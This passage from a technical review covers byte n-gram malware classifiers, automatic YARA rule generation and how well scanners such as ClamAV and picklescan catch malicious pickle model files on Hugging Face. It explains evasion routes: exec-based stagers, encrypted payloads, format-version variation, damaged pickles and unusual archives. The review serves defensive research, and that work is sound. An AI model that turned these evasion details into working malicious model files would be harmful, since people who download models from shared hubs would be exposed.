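Sampling is safe because of Zipf's law, under which the second most common item occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. If all possible 8-grams followed this law exactly, the millionth most common would occur about 2,225 times in a sample of 100 billion, and the two-millionth about 1,113 times. Chance moves such counts by around 50, so the sample would almost never rank these two in the wrong order. It would often misorder n-grams with neighboring ranks, but that matters little because they are almost equally common. When the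 researchers compared the sample with exact counts, it generally missed no more than 2% of the most common n-grams. Sampling undercounts n-grams that occur in clumps, such as those from the long runs of "do nothing" instructions in many programs.

Raff and colleagues used Zipf-Gramming to build a replacement for a classifier already in service. The old classifier used 8-grams from about 2.5 million files. They added 2.6 million files to train the new one, bringing the total to 5.1 million (6.6 TB). Zipf-Gramming extracted the 10 million most common 6-grams in four hours, a task that would have taken KiloGrams an estimated month. Elastic-net regression then kept about 33,000 of them, which made a 2 MB model.

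In the results below, F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Programs for .NET, a Microsoft platform, have their own rows because they store their code in a different form.

| Test files | Measure | New model | Old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the three months after the training data | F1 | 89.7 | 73.4 |
| | AUC | 96.0 | 91.4 |
| From nine months after deployment, 32-bit Windows | AUC | 96.2 | 92.0 |
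| 64-bit Windows | AUC | 94.6 | 64.4 |
| .NET | AUC | 94.6 | 97.6 |
| Malware that all engines first missed, 32-bit Windows | % detected | 49.0 | 32.5 |
| 64-bit Windows | % detected | 36.0 | 0.8 |
| .NET | % detected | 79.9 | 0.1 |

No antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged the malware in the last three rows when it first appeared, but many did 30 days later. The new model detected about 52% of these 4,063 files, and the old one about 20%. This is the best evidence that such a classifier can find malware before anyone has written a signature for it. The paper does not give a false-alarm rate for these figures, so they are hard to compare with any other scanner's.

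The size of the training set does not explain all of the improvement, because the new model was also trained on newer files and used shorter n-grams, selected from ten times as many candidates. Raff and colleagues also trained a model on a public dataset of 19.4 million files from the security company Sophos, nearly four times as many as in their own collection. This model was worse on every test, with an AUC of 85.4 on the standard one, and it detected less than 5% of each type of initially missed malware. Training on files similar to those the classifier will scan seems to matter more than training on a larger number of files.

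PDFs gave the weakest results of the five file types that Raff and colleagues compared in 2025, with an AUC of 82 to 83, against 94 or more for every type of program. PDF is the closest of the five to a model file, since it is mostly data but can also carry a script. KiloGrams reported an AUC of 99.7 on PDFs in 2019, but its malicious PDFs came from a malware archive and its harmless ones from a general crawl of the web, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart. The 2025 test took all its files from VirusTotal and is probably the better guide, though it had much less data.

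Raff and colleagues use the model as a first-pass filter. Some of their users need a detector that is under 2 MB, processes several gigabytes a second and answers within 10 milliseconds, and the researchers found no method except byte n-grams that met all three requirements. The filter scores every file and sends a smaller number on to slower tools or a human analyst. These later checks can correct its false alarms but not its misses, because they never receive the files it doesn't flag. The filter therefore needs a low threshold, and the later checks need enough capacity for the extra alarms.

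### What the n-grams turn out to be

Early papers often reported accuracies of 95% to 99% for byte n-gram classifiers. Users of a similar one built by Holt and Raff's team complained that it labelled everything as malware. All the harmless training files had come from Microsoft Windows installations, and the classifier had learned to detect pieces of the text "Copyright Microsoft Corporation".

Raff and colleagues (2016) measured how the source of the training files affects a classifier's accuracy. They trained one classifier on Windows system files and public malware, as most earlier researchers had done. It scored 99.6% on new files from the same sources but 68.1% on files from an antivirus company. Ten 6-grams were enough for 91% accuracy on data from the same sources, which is too few to plausibly capture what distinguishes malware in general. A classifier trained on the company's files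 generalized better, scoring 92.5% on test files from the company and 87.0% on files from the first classifier's sources.

Even with better data, the classifier relied mainly on text. Among the first 6-grams it selected was 4C33322E444C, which spells "L32.DL", part of the Windows library name KERNEL32.DLL. Others were fragments of GetProcAddress, a function that programs use to look up other functions. Names like these recur across files, while machine code changes when a programmer recompiles it because the addresses move. Selecting by frequency therefore favours names and padding.

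Raff and colleagues suspected that n-gram classifiers could learn nothing from a program's code. Zak and colleagues tested this by training separate classifiers on different parts of Windows programs.

| Part of the program | Accuracy on the company's test files |
|---|---|
| Header | 87.7% |
| Data | 84.4% |
| Names of imported functions | 88.7% |
| Code | 88.1% |
| Whole file | 92.5% |

The code carried usable information, but combining the four partial classifiers gave at most 89.8%, less than the whole-file classifier and little more than the best partial classifier. If the parts had carried different information, the combination should have done better. Zak and colleagues concluded that the n-grams from code mostly repeated information already in the imports and header.

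Longer n-grams have since provided some more specific evidence, because an analyst can recognise things in 64 bytes that are rarely recognisable in six. In the KiloGrams study, one 64-gram that occurred in 8% of the files in a public dataset was code that hid the name of a function the program was about to use. Others contained settings that malware changes to run whenever the computer starts, and one matched an icon that several malicious programs shared.

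Exact matching is still fragile because changing one byte removes the n-gram. *Hamm-Grams* (Everett, Raff and Holt, 2026) addresses this with n-grams that contain wildcards. For example, a short piece of code may have two equivalent versions, 55 29 D2 89 E5 and 55 31 D2 89 E5, and the pattern `55 ? D2 89 E5` matches both.

To find such patterns without comparing billions of n-grams with each other, Everett and colleagues use a hash function that tends to give similar n-grams the same value, then look for patterns only among n-grams that share a value. For two 8-grams that differ in two bytes, their approximate formula gives a 72% chance of agreement on each bit of the hash, compared with 50% for unrelated n-grams. Over ten bits, the similar pair is about 40 times as likely as an unrelated pair to share a value. The researchers report that the patterns helped sort a public set of Android malware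 into families and distinguish malicious Windows programs from harmless ones.

### From n-grams back to signatures

The n-grams that mark a file as malicious can also serve as signatures for an ordinary scanner. In 1994, IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and William Arnold developed a way to choose such signatures. Their program took the parts of a virus that stayed the same from copy to copy and estimated how likely each candidate string was to occur in ordinary software, using the frequencies of the shorter n-grams within it. A string made of rare n-grams is unlikely to occur there, so it should raise few false alarms. The method, which borrowed from speech recognition, performed almost as well as a human expert, and IBM built it into its antivirus software.

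KiloGrams gives a more direct route, because the regression weights already rank the n-grams. Raff and colleagues took the n-grams that pointed most strongly to one malware family, discarded those that were common elsewhere, and wrote a YARA rule that fired if any of the rest occurred. The rules had a median false-alarm rate of 0.0065% on harmless programs. When they tried the same for malware in general, no length worked well:

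| Length of n-grams | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bytes | 84.3% | 63.4% |
| 64 bytes | 43.2% | 18.4% |
| 128 bytes | 21.6% | 1.4% |
| 256 bytes | 5.0% | 0% |
| 512 bytes | 21.2% | 0.01% |
| 1,024 bytes | 23.3% | 0.05% |

The classifier had reached 98.2% accuracy on the same collection with 8-grams. This is partly because a classifier adds up many weak pieces of evidence, including evidence that a file is harmless, while each n-gram in this kind of rule has to be conclusive on its own.

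Combining n-grams with "and" as well as "or" helps. AutoYara, which Raff, Zak and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Yara Rule Generation Using Biclustering*, introduced, builds a rule from a handful of files that belong to the same family. For each n-gram length from 8 to 1,024 bytes, it does the following:

1. It finds the most common n-grams in the files.
2. It discards n-grams that consist largely of padding or have very little variety in their bytes, and any that are common in a reference collection of 600,000 programs.
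3. It looks for groups of files that share groups of n-grams, a procedure called biclustering.
4. It joins the n-grams in a group with "and" and the groups with "or".

Suppose three files share the n-grams a, b and c, and two others share d and e. The basic rule would be (a and b and c) or (d and e). Having to match every n-gram would be too strict for new variants, so AutoYara requires only a minimum number from each group. One of its rules requires 20 of 27 strings or 7 of another 9. It then keeps the n-gram length whose rule covers the most input files, with a penalty for rules that have fewer than five n-grams.

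Raff and colleagues tested AutoYara's rules for 20 malware families on more than 90 million files submitted to VirusTotal in the previous 90 days. For 11 families, every match they checked was correct. A rule built from two sample files found 6,520 copies of the WannaCry ransomware. Six other rules each matched at least 10,000 files, almost none of them from the intended family.

At the security company Elastic, AutoYara and three analysts wrote rules for 24 malware families that were hard to detect. AutoYara took between 24 seconds and 8 minutes per family, and the least experienced analyst took between 10 minutes and an hour. Of AutoYara's 24 rules, 22 had a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, Elastic's limit for a usable rule. The rules caught anywhere from none to all of their target family, with a median of two thirds. The researchers estimate that the tool would save analysts 44% to 86% of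 the time they spend writing rules. They also note that a skilled analyst with enough time writes better rules, and that packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's contents, defeats the method.

AutoYara does less well on collections where the families are mixed or badly labelled. Ninan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPYara*, ran it on about 71,000 malicious programs that an antivirus company had collected over eight years in the United States, Brazil and Japan. They found that most of the variation in its results came from the random starting points of its clustering, and that it assumed too few subgroups within a family. Their version chooses the starting points by comparing files for similarity, and estimates the number of subgroups from how earlier samples of the family had clustered. Its best configuration added 14 percentage points to the share of samples that the rules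 covered.

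## What byte patterns can and cannot see in a pickle file

In one respect, pickle files suit byte patterns better than Windows programs do. Recompiling a program changes its machine code, but a pickle contains the names of the functions it imports as plain text, and the pickle module does not compress or encrypt its output.

### What stays readable

The 62-byte pickle of a `Data` object, the harmless example from Hugging Face's page on pickle scanning, has 29 bytes of readable text: the module name `__main__`, the class name `Data`, the attribute name `important_stuff` and the value 42. The other 33 bytes are opcodes, lengths and a header. The import takes up 19 bytes:

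| Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `8c 08` | A text of 8 bytes follows |
| `5f 5f 6d 61 69 6e 5f 5f` | `__main__` |
| `94` | Copy the text into the memo |
| `8c 04` | A text of 4 bytes follows |
| `44 61 74 61` | `Data` |
| `94` | Copy the text into the memo |
| `93` | STACK_GLOBAL: import the second name from the module with the first name |

A malicious import has the same form. Ohayon and colleagues show a pickle that starts ransomware, and the name of the function it calls is visible in a hex viewer.

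The function's arguments are often readable too. An attacker who needs more than a single call usually includes a Python script as text. A signature can then match any part of the script, such as a line of code, a server address or a password.

### Three attack tools inside pickles

HiddenLayer's *Pickle Files* (2022) describes three malicious pickles that the security company found in public repositories that year. Each one imports `exec`, a built-in Python function that runs text as code, and calls it with a script that copies machine code into memory and starts it. The machine code is a stager, a small program that connects to the attacker's server, usually to fetch a larger program.

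The stagers came from known tools. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product for testing a company's defences, but criminals also use it. Mythic is an open-source alternative, and Metasploit is a widely used collection of attack programs.

| | First pickle | Second pickle | Third pickle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeared | January 2022 | July 2022 | November 2022 |
| Tool | Cobalt Strike | Cobalt Strike stager, with a server linked to Mythic | Metasploit |
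| Pickle version | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Readable | Import of `exec`, whole loading script | Import of `exec`, whole loading script | Import of `exec`, short outer script with a decryption key |
| Not readable | Machine code, encoded as text | Machine code, encoded as text | Loading script (encrypted), machine code (stored as a large number) |

HiddenLayer could not tell whether anyone had used these files in an attack. It doubted that they were research or authorised tests, because other malware had used the same server addresses.

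The first two scripts use different variable names and line breaks, but they call the same Windows functions to reserve memory, copy the machine code there and start it. A YARA rule could use this:

```
rule example_pickle_stager {
  strings:
    $import = { 62 75 69 6C 74 69 6E 73 ( 0A | 94 8C 04 ) 65 78 65 63 }
    $a = "VirtualAlloc"
    $b = "RtlMoveMemory"
    $c = "CreateThread"
  condition:
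    $import and 2 of ($a, $b, $c)
}
```

The first string is the module name `builtins` followed by the function name `exec`. Version 3 of the format puts a line break between them, and version 4 puts three other bytes there, so the rule allows both. There is no reason for a harmless model to combine this import with two of those Windows functions. The rule matches the first two pickles and should match other files that reuse the script, even with a new server address.

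The rule misses the third pickle because the names of the Windows functions are inside the encrypted part. The outer script needs the decryption key, so the key has to be in the file, and an analyst who has seen this file could use the key's 16 characters as a signature. That signature would work only until the attacker changed the key.

A signature for the stager's raw machine code would match none of the three pickles. In the first, for example, the attacker encoded the machine code as text several times over, so each byte takes up about seven characters. Antivirus signatures that match the same stager in a Windows program therefore may not help until someone decodes the script.

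A byte n-gram classifier would depend less on exact copies. The first two scripts both contain the 35-character string `ctypes.windll.kernel32.VirtualAlloc`, which has 30 overlapping 6-grams. Changing one character in the middle breaks a signature for the whole string but removes only six of the 6-grams. The classifier would still need to be trained on malicious pickles. One trained on Windows programs would rely on n-grams from `KERNEL32.DLL` in capitals, but these scripts have the name in lower case.

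### Names that harmless files also contain

A pattern short enough to match many attacks can also match ordinary models. Ohayon and colleagues cite `getattr`, a built-in Python function that looks up part of an object by name. It can help an attacker, but Hugging Face's transformers library also uses it in `training_args.bin`, an automatically saved file of training settings that is very common on the hub. The same is true of `functools.partial`, which fills in some of a function's arguments in advance.

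Harmless files contain `getattr` because they use it, so a longer or more exact pattern for the name will not remove these false alarms. Long runs of weights can also produce matches by chance, but a seven-letter name would occur by chance in only about one in seven million random files of 10 GB. Import scanners also raise false alarms on these two functions, and Ohayon and colleagues put the share of wrong alarms on Hugging Face at about 98%.

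A plain string search also cannot distinguish a function's name from the same letters elsewhere, a problem that import scanners mostly avoid. Few harmless models import Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code. But the settings in `training_args.bin` include names such as `eval_steps`, where `eval` is short for evaluation, so a pattern for those four letters would match every such file.

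An analyst can fix this by including the opcodes around the name. In version 4 of the format, an import of `eval` normally contains these bytes:

`8c 04 65 76 61 6c 94 93`

The first two bytes mean that a string of exactly four bytes follows, which rules out `eval_steps`. The last byte is STACK_GLOBAL, which means that the string is the name of something to import. This pattern should raise very few false alarms, but it matches only one way of writing the import.

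For `getattr`, the useful evidence is how the file uses the function, so the analyst has to add a second condition, as in the rule for the stagers. Each added condition can also cause the rule to miss more variants.

### One program, many sequences of bytes

According to Cisco AI Defense's *Pickle Fuzzer*, a tool that generates test files for pickle readers, the pickle format has six versions, numbered 0 to 5. Current Python releases can read all six. The person saving a file can choose the version, but most people use the default, which changed from version 3 to version 4 in Python 3.8 and to version 5 in Python 3.14. PyTorch still uses version 2 unless the user asks for another.

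The pair `(1, 2)` shows how much the bytes can differ for the same harmless value:

| Version | Bytes | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `28 49 31 0a 49 32 0a 74 70 30 0a 2e` | 12 |
| 1 | `28 4b 01 4b 02 74 71 00 2e` | 9 |
| 2 | `80 02 4b 01 4b 02 86 71 00 2e` | 10 |
| 3 | `80 03 4b 01 4b 02 86 71 00 2e` | 10 |
| 4 | `80 04 95 07 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 4b 01 4b 02 86 94 2e` | 18 |
| 5 | `80 05 95 07 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 4b 01 4b 02 86 94 2e` | 18 |

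Versions 1 to 5 share only the four bytes `4b 01 4b 02`, apart from the final full stop. Version 0 writes the numbers as text and shares no two consecutive bytes with any of versions 2 to 5. A signature covering the whole version 4 pickle would not match any of the others, even version 5's, which differs by a single byte.

Imports vary in the same way. Versions 0 to 3 use the opcode GLOBAL, while versions 4 and 5 use STACK_GLOBAL. In versions 0 to 2, Python also writes the module name `builtins` as `__builtin__`, its Python 2 name, so that Python 2 can load the file. The example rule for the stagers would need another string to cover those versions, which include PyTorch's default.

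The bytes for an object can also depend on what comes before it in the file. In versions 1 to 3, each instruction that copies a value into the memo is followed by the value's memo number. The same object gets number 0 if it comes first in the file and a higher number if it is saved after five others. A pattern that spans one of these instructions needs a wildcard for the number.

Text is also stored in several forms. The "é" in "café" takes one byte in version 0 and two in later versions. Version 0 replaces every line break in a text with six characters, so a pattern that spans two lines of a script in version 0 fails in later versions, and vice versa.

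Scripts may themselves contain encoded text, most often in Base64, which turns every three bytes into four characters. The same passage can take three forms in Base64, depending on where it starts within a group of three bytes. YARA has an option that searches for all three forms, but it handles only one layer of encoding.

A compressor replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones, so its output for a given piece of text depends on what comes before it and on the compressor's settings. Signatures for compressed data are therefore rarely worth writing, and detection depends heavily on which formats the scanner can unpack. ClamAV's list of file types includes ZIP, 7z, gzip, xz and several others, but pickles also occur in less common wrappers. When Ohayon and colleagues put malicious pickles into nine kinds of wrapper, existing scanners of all types failed on almost all of them.

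PyTorch alone has used several file layouts. Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) lists six that are ZIP archives. Some contain one pickle and others two, the pickles' names vary, and one layout also contains Python code. A signature applied only to files named `data.pkl` would miss some of these pickles.

Normalisation can remove some of this variation. In JavaScript, ClamAV renames local variables to a standard form, decodes hexadecimal text and evens out the spacing. Normalising Python code in a similar way would have made HiddenLayer's first two scripts look much more alike. But ClamAV's documentation describes normalisation only for plain text, HTML and JavaScript, and most pickles count as binary data.

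An analyst can cover several forms by joining patterns with "or", which is manageable for the six format versions. Text encodings and compression are harder to cover because they can be combined. Reading the pickle's opcodes first, as import scanners do, removes the differences between versions, but the scanner then has to parse the format.

### What Cisco added to ClamAV in 2025

In 2025 Cisco announced two changes to ClamAV for AI models, and only one of them concerns pickle.

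Version 1.5 of the engine, released in October 2025, labels some model files as AI models. Snyder, in *Add CL_TYPE_AI_MODEL and associated file type magic signatures*, gives the code for this change, which recognises three formats by their opening bytes:

- GGUF files, by the letters GGUF followed by a version number from 1 to 3;
- ONNX files, by the name of the program that created them, such as `pytorch` or `tf2onnx`, near the start;
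- TensorFlow Lite files, by the characters TFL3 at offset 4.

Pickle, PyTorch and safetensors are on a list of formats to consider later. The engine labels the files it recognises but otherwise treats them like any other binary data and has no parser for them. For now, the label's main use is that other programs using the engine can read it. The release notes for versions 1.5.3 to 1.5.5 (July to November 2026) mention no further model formats.

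The other change is a set of signatures for dangerous loading instructions in `.pt` and `.pkl` files. Cisco says that scanning takes milliseconds per file, that it scans every public file on Hugging Face, and that ClamAV is the only antivirus engine that detects malicious models both there and on VirusTotal.

Ohayon and colleagues measured a much slower speed than Cisco reported. ClamAV 1.5.1 took 11.9 seconds per file on average, against 0.17 seconds for picklescan. They ran each scanner separately on every file, so much of ClamAV's time may have gone into loading its signature database. A hub would load the database once and keep it in memory, so Cisco's figure may be right for the matching alone.

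The claim about coverage is harder to accept, since ClamAV missed most of the malicious pickles in both large collections on which Ohayon and colleagues tested it. A scanner that checks every file can still miss most malicious ones if its signatures cover only some forms of attack.

Cisco uses more than signatures to protect its own customers. Its Cerberus service checks models as they arrive on Hugging Face. Cisco says the service combines inspection of the pickle with metadata and sandboxing (running a file in an isolated environment to see what it does). Cisco's security products use the results to block downloads and email attachments.

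### Two models that no scanner flagged

In January 2025, researchers at the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code but had no "unsafe" warning. When loaded, the pickles opened a reverse shell to a fixed server address. The payload was ordinary, and its Python code was visible once the researchers extracted the pickle.

The main reason picklescan missed it was that it read the files differently from the software that loads them. There were two differences:

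1. The models were in a different type of archive from the one PyTorch normally uses, and picklescan could not open it.
2. The pickles were damaged after the malicious part. Picklescan stopped with an error and reported no dangerous functions. Python's pickle machine runs each instruction as it reads it, so it would have run the malicious part before reaching the damage.

The first difference also limited the danger, because PyTorch's loading function could not open those archives either, so a victim would have had to unpack the model some other way. Karlo Zanki, who analysed the files for ReversingLabs, thought they looked more like a test of a new method than an active attack, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*.

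ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. Picklescan now detects dangerous functions in damaged pickles, and it has supported the other archive type since version 0.0.20, according to the changelog in Safety CLI's *Picklescan* (2025). Similar problems soon appeared, and version 0.0.23 fixed two flaws that caused picklescan to crash on ZIP archives that PyTorch could open.

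According to ReversingLabs, Hugging Face has said it could ban pickle, do nothing, or look for a middle way and make pickle as safe as possible. It chose the third option.

Byte matching should have an advantage with damaged pickles because it does not need the pickle to be valid. The name of an imported function is in the file even if the rest is damaged, and ClamAV can open the type of archive the attackers used. But heise online's *Hugging Face* describes a screenshot in which ClamAV found no problem in one of the models. Cisco had not yet announced its signatures for pickles, so ClamAV may have had nothing to match.

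The later signatures do not seem to have solved the problem. Ohayon and colleagues ran ClamAV 1.5.1 on five malicious files, four of them from this case, and it detected none.

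## How many malicious pickles the scanners caught in tests

In February 2026, Ohayon and colleagues published what seems to be the largest test of ClamAV on malicious pickles. They ran ClamAV and four other scanners on 727 pickle files from Hugging Face, 648 harmless and 79 malicious. ClamAV detected 3.8% of the malicious files and passed 99.85% of the harmless ones.

The researchers labelled the files themselves because they trusted no existing tool to do it. They wrote Pickle2py, a program that converts a pickle into equivalent Python code without running it, and searched that code for operations that loading a model does not require. A file could therefore count as malicious even if its code did no damage.

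Pickle2py uses code from picklescan to find pickles and translates them with Fickling, an open-source analysis tool from Trail of Bits. Files that these tools could not read probably never got a label, so the collection may lack the damaged and oddly packaged pickles on which byte matching should have an advantage.

| Scanner | What it checks | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
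| ClamAV 1.5.1 | Byte signatures | 3.8% | 0.15% |
| VirusTotal | Earlier verdicts of many antivirus engines, looked up by hash | 7.7% | 0.23% |
| Fickling | The pickle's reconstructed code | 57.1% | 14.3% |
| picklescan 0.0.30 | Imports, against lists of safe and dangerous ones | 97.5% | 100% |
| ModelScan | Imports, against a denylist | 100% | 100% |

ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, caught every malicious pickle in the test, but it also flagged every harmless file, so its detection rate doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. Much the same is true of picklescan.

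The 648 harmless files are probably not typical. On another collection, the same researchers found that picklescan raised false alarms on only 7.5% of harmless files, and Hugging Face marked about two thirds of recent popular pickles as safe. All 648 files must contain something that picklescan flags, perhaps because the researchers drew them from files that scanners had already flagged. If so, they look more like attacks than most pickles do, and ClamAV's false-alarm rate on ordinary pickles may be below 0.15%.

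### How many files the percentages stand for

ClamAV's figures come from three detections among 79 malicious files and one false alarm among 648 harmless ones. Because these counts are so small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 0.8% to 10.7% for the detection rate and from 0.004% to 0.86% for the false-alarm rate. If the one flagged harmless file was mislabelled, ClamAV raised no false alarms. ClamAV missed the great majority of these malicious files, but the test is too small to show whether it would raise 40 or 8,600 false alarms in a million harmless files.

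VirusTotal's percentages match 4 detections among 52 malicious files and one false alarm among about 435 harmless ones, not the full sets of 79 and 648. The researchers sent VirusTotal only each file's MD5 hash, so it could return a verdict only for files it had seen before. They seem to have left the other files out of the calculation. A user who looks up an unknown file gets no warning, so counting those files as misses would be fairer and would lower the detection rate to 5.1%.

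Fickling's percentages are consistent with results for only 77 or 154 of the 727 files, which is odd because the researchers had used Fickling to translate the files for labelling. ModelScan's scores are consistent with results for at most 74 of the 79 malicious files. The table's rows therefore cover different subsets of the collection, so small differences between scanners mean little.

The test may also understate what ClamAV can do. Ohayon and colleagues give the engine's exact version but not the date of its signature database, which matters more for pickles. They also do not mention raising ClamAV's default size limits, so ClamAV may have skipped the larger files and reported them as clean.

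Ohayon and colleagues were promoting their own detector, which classifies files by how often each opcode occurs. They had a reason to want existing scanners to look weak, and little reason to test how well byte patterns could do with better signatures. But they published the collection, so others can repeat the test.

### The same files in four tests

ClamAV did better on a second collection, which Kellas and colleagues had assembled to test their restricted loader, PickleBall. It contains 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, some real and some synthetic. ClamAV detected 26.8% of the malicious files and raised false alarms on 0.85% of the harmless ones. These rates are consistent with 19 detections among 71 malicious files and two false alarms among about 235 harmless ones, although Ohayon and colleagues list 82 malicious and 255 harmless files.

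The detection rate was most likely higher because many of these malicious files came from earlier studies, which gave signature writers more chance to see them. Ohayon and colleagues also found less variety in this collection, and one signature can match several similar files.

VirusTotal detected only 7.7% of the malicious pickles in the second collection, fewer than ClamAV alone, although ClamAV is one of the engines it runs. A fresh scan by every engine should have caught at least as many as ClamAV did, which suggests that the lookup returned old verdicts, or none.

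Two other teams have since used the same collection. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) tested four scanners on it to compare them with their own detector, which runs a model and watches its system calls. Qin and colleagues added 706 harmless files from Hugging Face, seven malicious pickles in unusual packaging and two attacks of their own. They also reclassified one file from malicious to harmless after inspecting it. Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

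| Scanner | Ohayon and colleagues | Kellas and colleagues | Ali and Case | Qin and colleagues, larger collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | 26.8%, 0.85% | | | |
| VirusTotal | 7.7%, 7.2% | | | |
| ModelScan | 100%, 100% | 89.3%, 6.3% | 89.3%, 6.3% | 91.6%, 4.9% |
| picklescan | 97.2%, 7.5% | | 94.0%, 6.3% | 100%, 28.7% |
| Fickling | 88.2%, 42.9% | | 2.4%, 100% | 98.8%, 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | | | 97.6%, 36.1% | |

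Three teams found that ModelScan passes about 95% of harmless files, while Ohayon and colleagues found that it passes none. Ohayon's team counted any non-zero number in the tool's "Total Issues" field as an alarm, and probably made a mistake in running the tool or reading its output. An error this large makes the other figures from the same test somewhat less trustworthy too. ClamAV's low detection rate is easier to believe, because other evidence supports it.

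Kellas and colleagues examined the nine malicious files that ModelScan missed. Five called functions that were not on its denylist. Three fetched a further payload while loading, so that payload was not in the file ModelScan scanned. In the ninth, the payload came after the first STOP opcode, where ModelScan stopped reading. Python also stops there, so that payload would not have run on an ordinary load.

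Fickling detected 2.4% of malicious files in one test and 98.8% in another that used mostly the same files, but its results would have been almost useless to a user in both. Ali and Case report that it could not parse PyTorch's archives and crashed on some opcodes. Qin and colleagues got a result for nearly every file, but Fickling flagged almost all of them because its default allowlist contains little besides a few built-in Python types.

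The picklescan results probably differ because the teams counted different things as alarms. The tool can report an import as dangerous or as unknown. The figures from Qin and colleagues imply about 95 false alarms on the harmless PickleBall files, while Ali and Case counted 16, so Qin and colleagues seem to have included the warnings about unknown imports.

Qin and colleagues also calculated each scanner's rate only from the files it could read. None of the three scanners could read the seven oddly packaged pickles. If unread files count as misses, picklescan detected at most 85 of 92 malicious files, not 100%, and ModelScan detected 76, or 83%.

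The labels in the PickleBall collection are imperfect as well. Ali and Case ran all 84 files labeled malicious. They agree with Qin and colleagues that one contains no malicious payload, and they found that 16 others only print a message. Four more write harmless files, and four fail before they do anything. An antivirus company has little reason to write a signature for a pickle that only prints a message, so some of ClamAV's misses on this collection may not matter much to users. An import scanner flags such files because it checks what a pickle could do.

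### Wrapped files, real attacks and test uploads

Attackers can also package a pickle so that a scanner fails to read it. Ali and Case tested ten examples, most of them compressed or archived pickles, and the scanners did nearly as badly as on the nine wrapped files from Ohayon and colleagues. ModelScan detected two, picklescan and Fickling three each, and ModelAudit five. Ali and Case did not test ClamAV, which can open many archive formats, but unpacking a file helps only if a signature matches its contents.

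In another 15 cases, Ali and Case kept the same kind of attack but varied the function that carried it out. ModelScan caught 7, picklescan 11, ModelAudit 14 and Fickling all 15. Both sets measure how well scanners handle known evasion methods, but not how often attackers use those methods.

Ohayon and colleagues also ran the other scanners on the five files from actual malicious uploads that ClamAV had missed. Picklescan and ModelScan each detected four, Fickling one and VirusTotal none.

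The one file that did not come from the ReversingLabs case is a pickle made with joblib, a library for saving scikit-learn models. Its imports look like those of an ordinary model, but it runs an operating-system command when loaded. The paper says in one place that ClamAV flagged this file as suspicious and every other scanner called it safe, but in another that ClamAV detected none of the five files. The first statement may describe Hugging Face's scan and the second the researchers' own, in which case Hugging Face's ClamAV had signatures or settings that the researchers' lacked.

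If the first statement is right, this file is the best published example of why a hub might run ClamAV alongside import scanners. For such a hub, ClamAV's total detection rate matters less than the number of malicious files that only ClamAV catches. None of these studies reports that number.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a test on Hugging Face. With the hub's permission, the researchers uploaded 11 files, of which seven opened a command shell when loaded. Hugging Face showed "No issue" from ClamAV for all 11. Six of the seven attacks used Keras or skops, two other ways of saving models, for which ClamAV had no specific checks. The seventh was an ordinary malicious pickle, which Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners both marked as unsafe.

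Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. The hub had flagged six of them and part of a seventh. Since its scanners include ClamAV, ClamAV probably caught no more than seven of the 41. The other scanners did better when Ali and Case ran them on the same models:

| Scanner | Detected, of 41 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's scanners, at the time | 6, plus 1 in part | 15% to 17% |
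| ModelScan | 12 | 29% |
| picklescan | 23 | 56% |
| Fickling | 33 | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 93% |

These rates are probably lower than the scanners would achieve on ordinary attacks. Of the 41 repositories, 24 have "bypass" in their names, so their owners apparently built them to get past scanners. Ali and Case considered only two of the 41 to be real malware. One opened a reverse shell, and people downloaded it 108 times in three days without a warning from the hub. Hugging Face had flagged the other, which collected details of the victim's system and sent them out.

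In the published tests, ClamAV caught at best about a quarter of malicious pickles. Cisco may have improved its signatures since, but no one can know unless it publishes its own measurements. Its announcement of the pickle signatures gives no detection rate, though in it Julien Chaumond, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, promises "comprehensive protection against both traditional malware and threats unique to AI models".

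### Run times

| Scanner | Ohayon and colleagues, mean | Qin and colleagues, mean | Ali and Case, mean | Ali and Case, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | 11.9 s | | | |
| VirusTotal lookup | 3.1 s | | | |
| ModelScan | 2.8 s | 0.16 s | 3.4 s | 2.3 s |
| picklescan | 0.17 s | 0.21 s | 3.3 s | 0.07 s |
| Fickling | 0.04 s | 0.25 s | 0.21 s | 0.06 s |

The three teams used different computers and files. A few slow files raised picklescan's mean above its median in the last two columns, and Ali and Case recorded a maximum scan time of over two minutes for it.

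One machine scanning a million files one after another would need 137 days at ClamAV's 11.9 seconds per file and two days at picklescan's 0.17 seconds. ClamAV's figure probably overstates what a hub would need, because it includes loading the database again for each file. PickleBall's time in the same comparison also counts a one-off cost for every file. Ohayon and colleagues give it as 14,000.42 milliseconds per file, which seems to be the sum of two figures from Kellas and colleagues, a median of 14.0 seconds to prepare a policy and 0.42 milliseconds of extra time for each load. PickleBall prepares a policy only once for each version of a library.

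If Cisco's claim of milliseconds per file holds for the matching alone, ClamAV's total time would be far shorter. At 10 milliseconds per file, a million files would take under three hours.

### What the rates mean for a million files

Suppose a hub receives a million pickle files, of which 100 are malicious. This proportion is realistic. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports 91 malicious models from three months of scanning a mirror of Hugging Face. Ali and Case say that study covered over 705,000 models, which makes the rate about 130 per million. Their own count of 41 in 105,000 is about 390 per million, or about 19 per million excluding test uploads.

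With ClamAV's rates from the first collection, the calculation is:

- Malicious files caught: 100 × 3.8% ≈ 4
- Malicious files missed: 100 − 4 = 96
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.154% ≈ 1,540

Only about one alarm in 400 would be correct. The other measured rates give these results:

| Scanner and source of the rates | Caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms for each malicious file caught |
|---|---|---|---|
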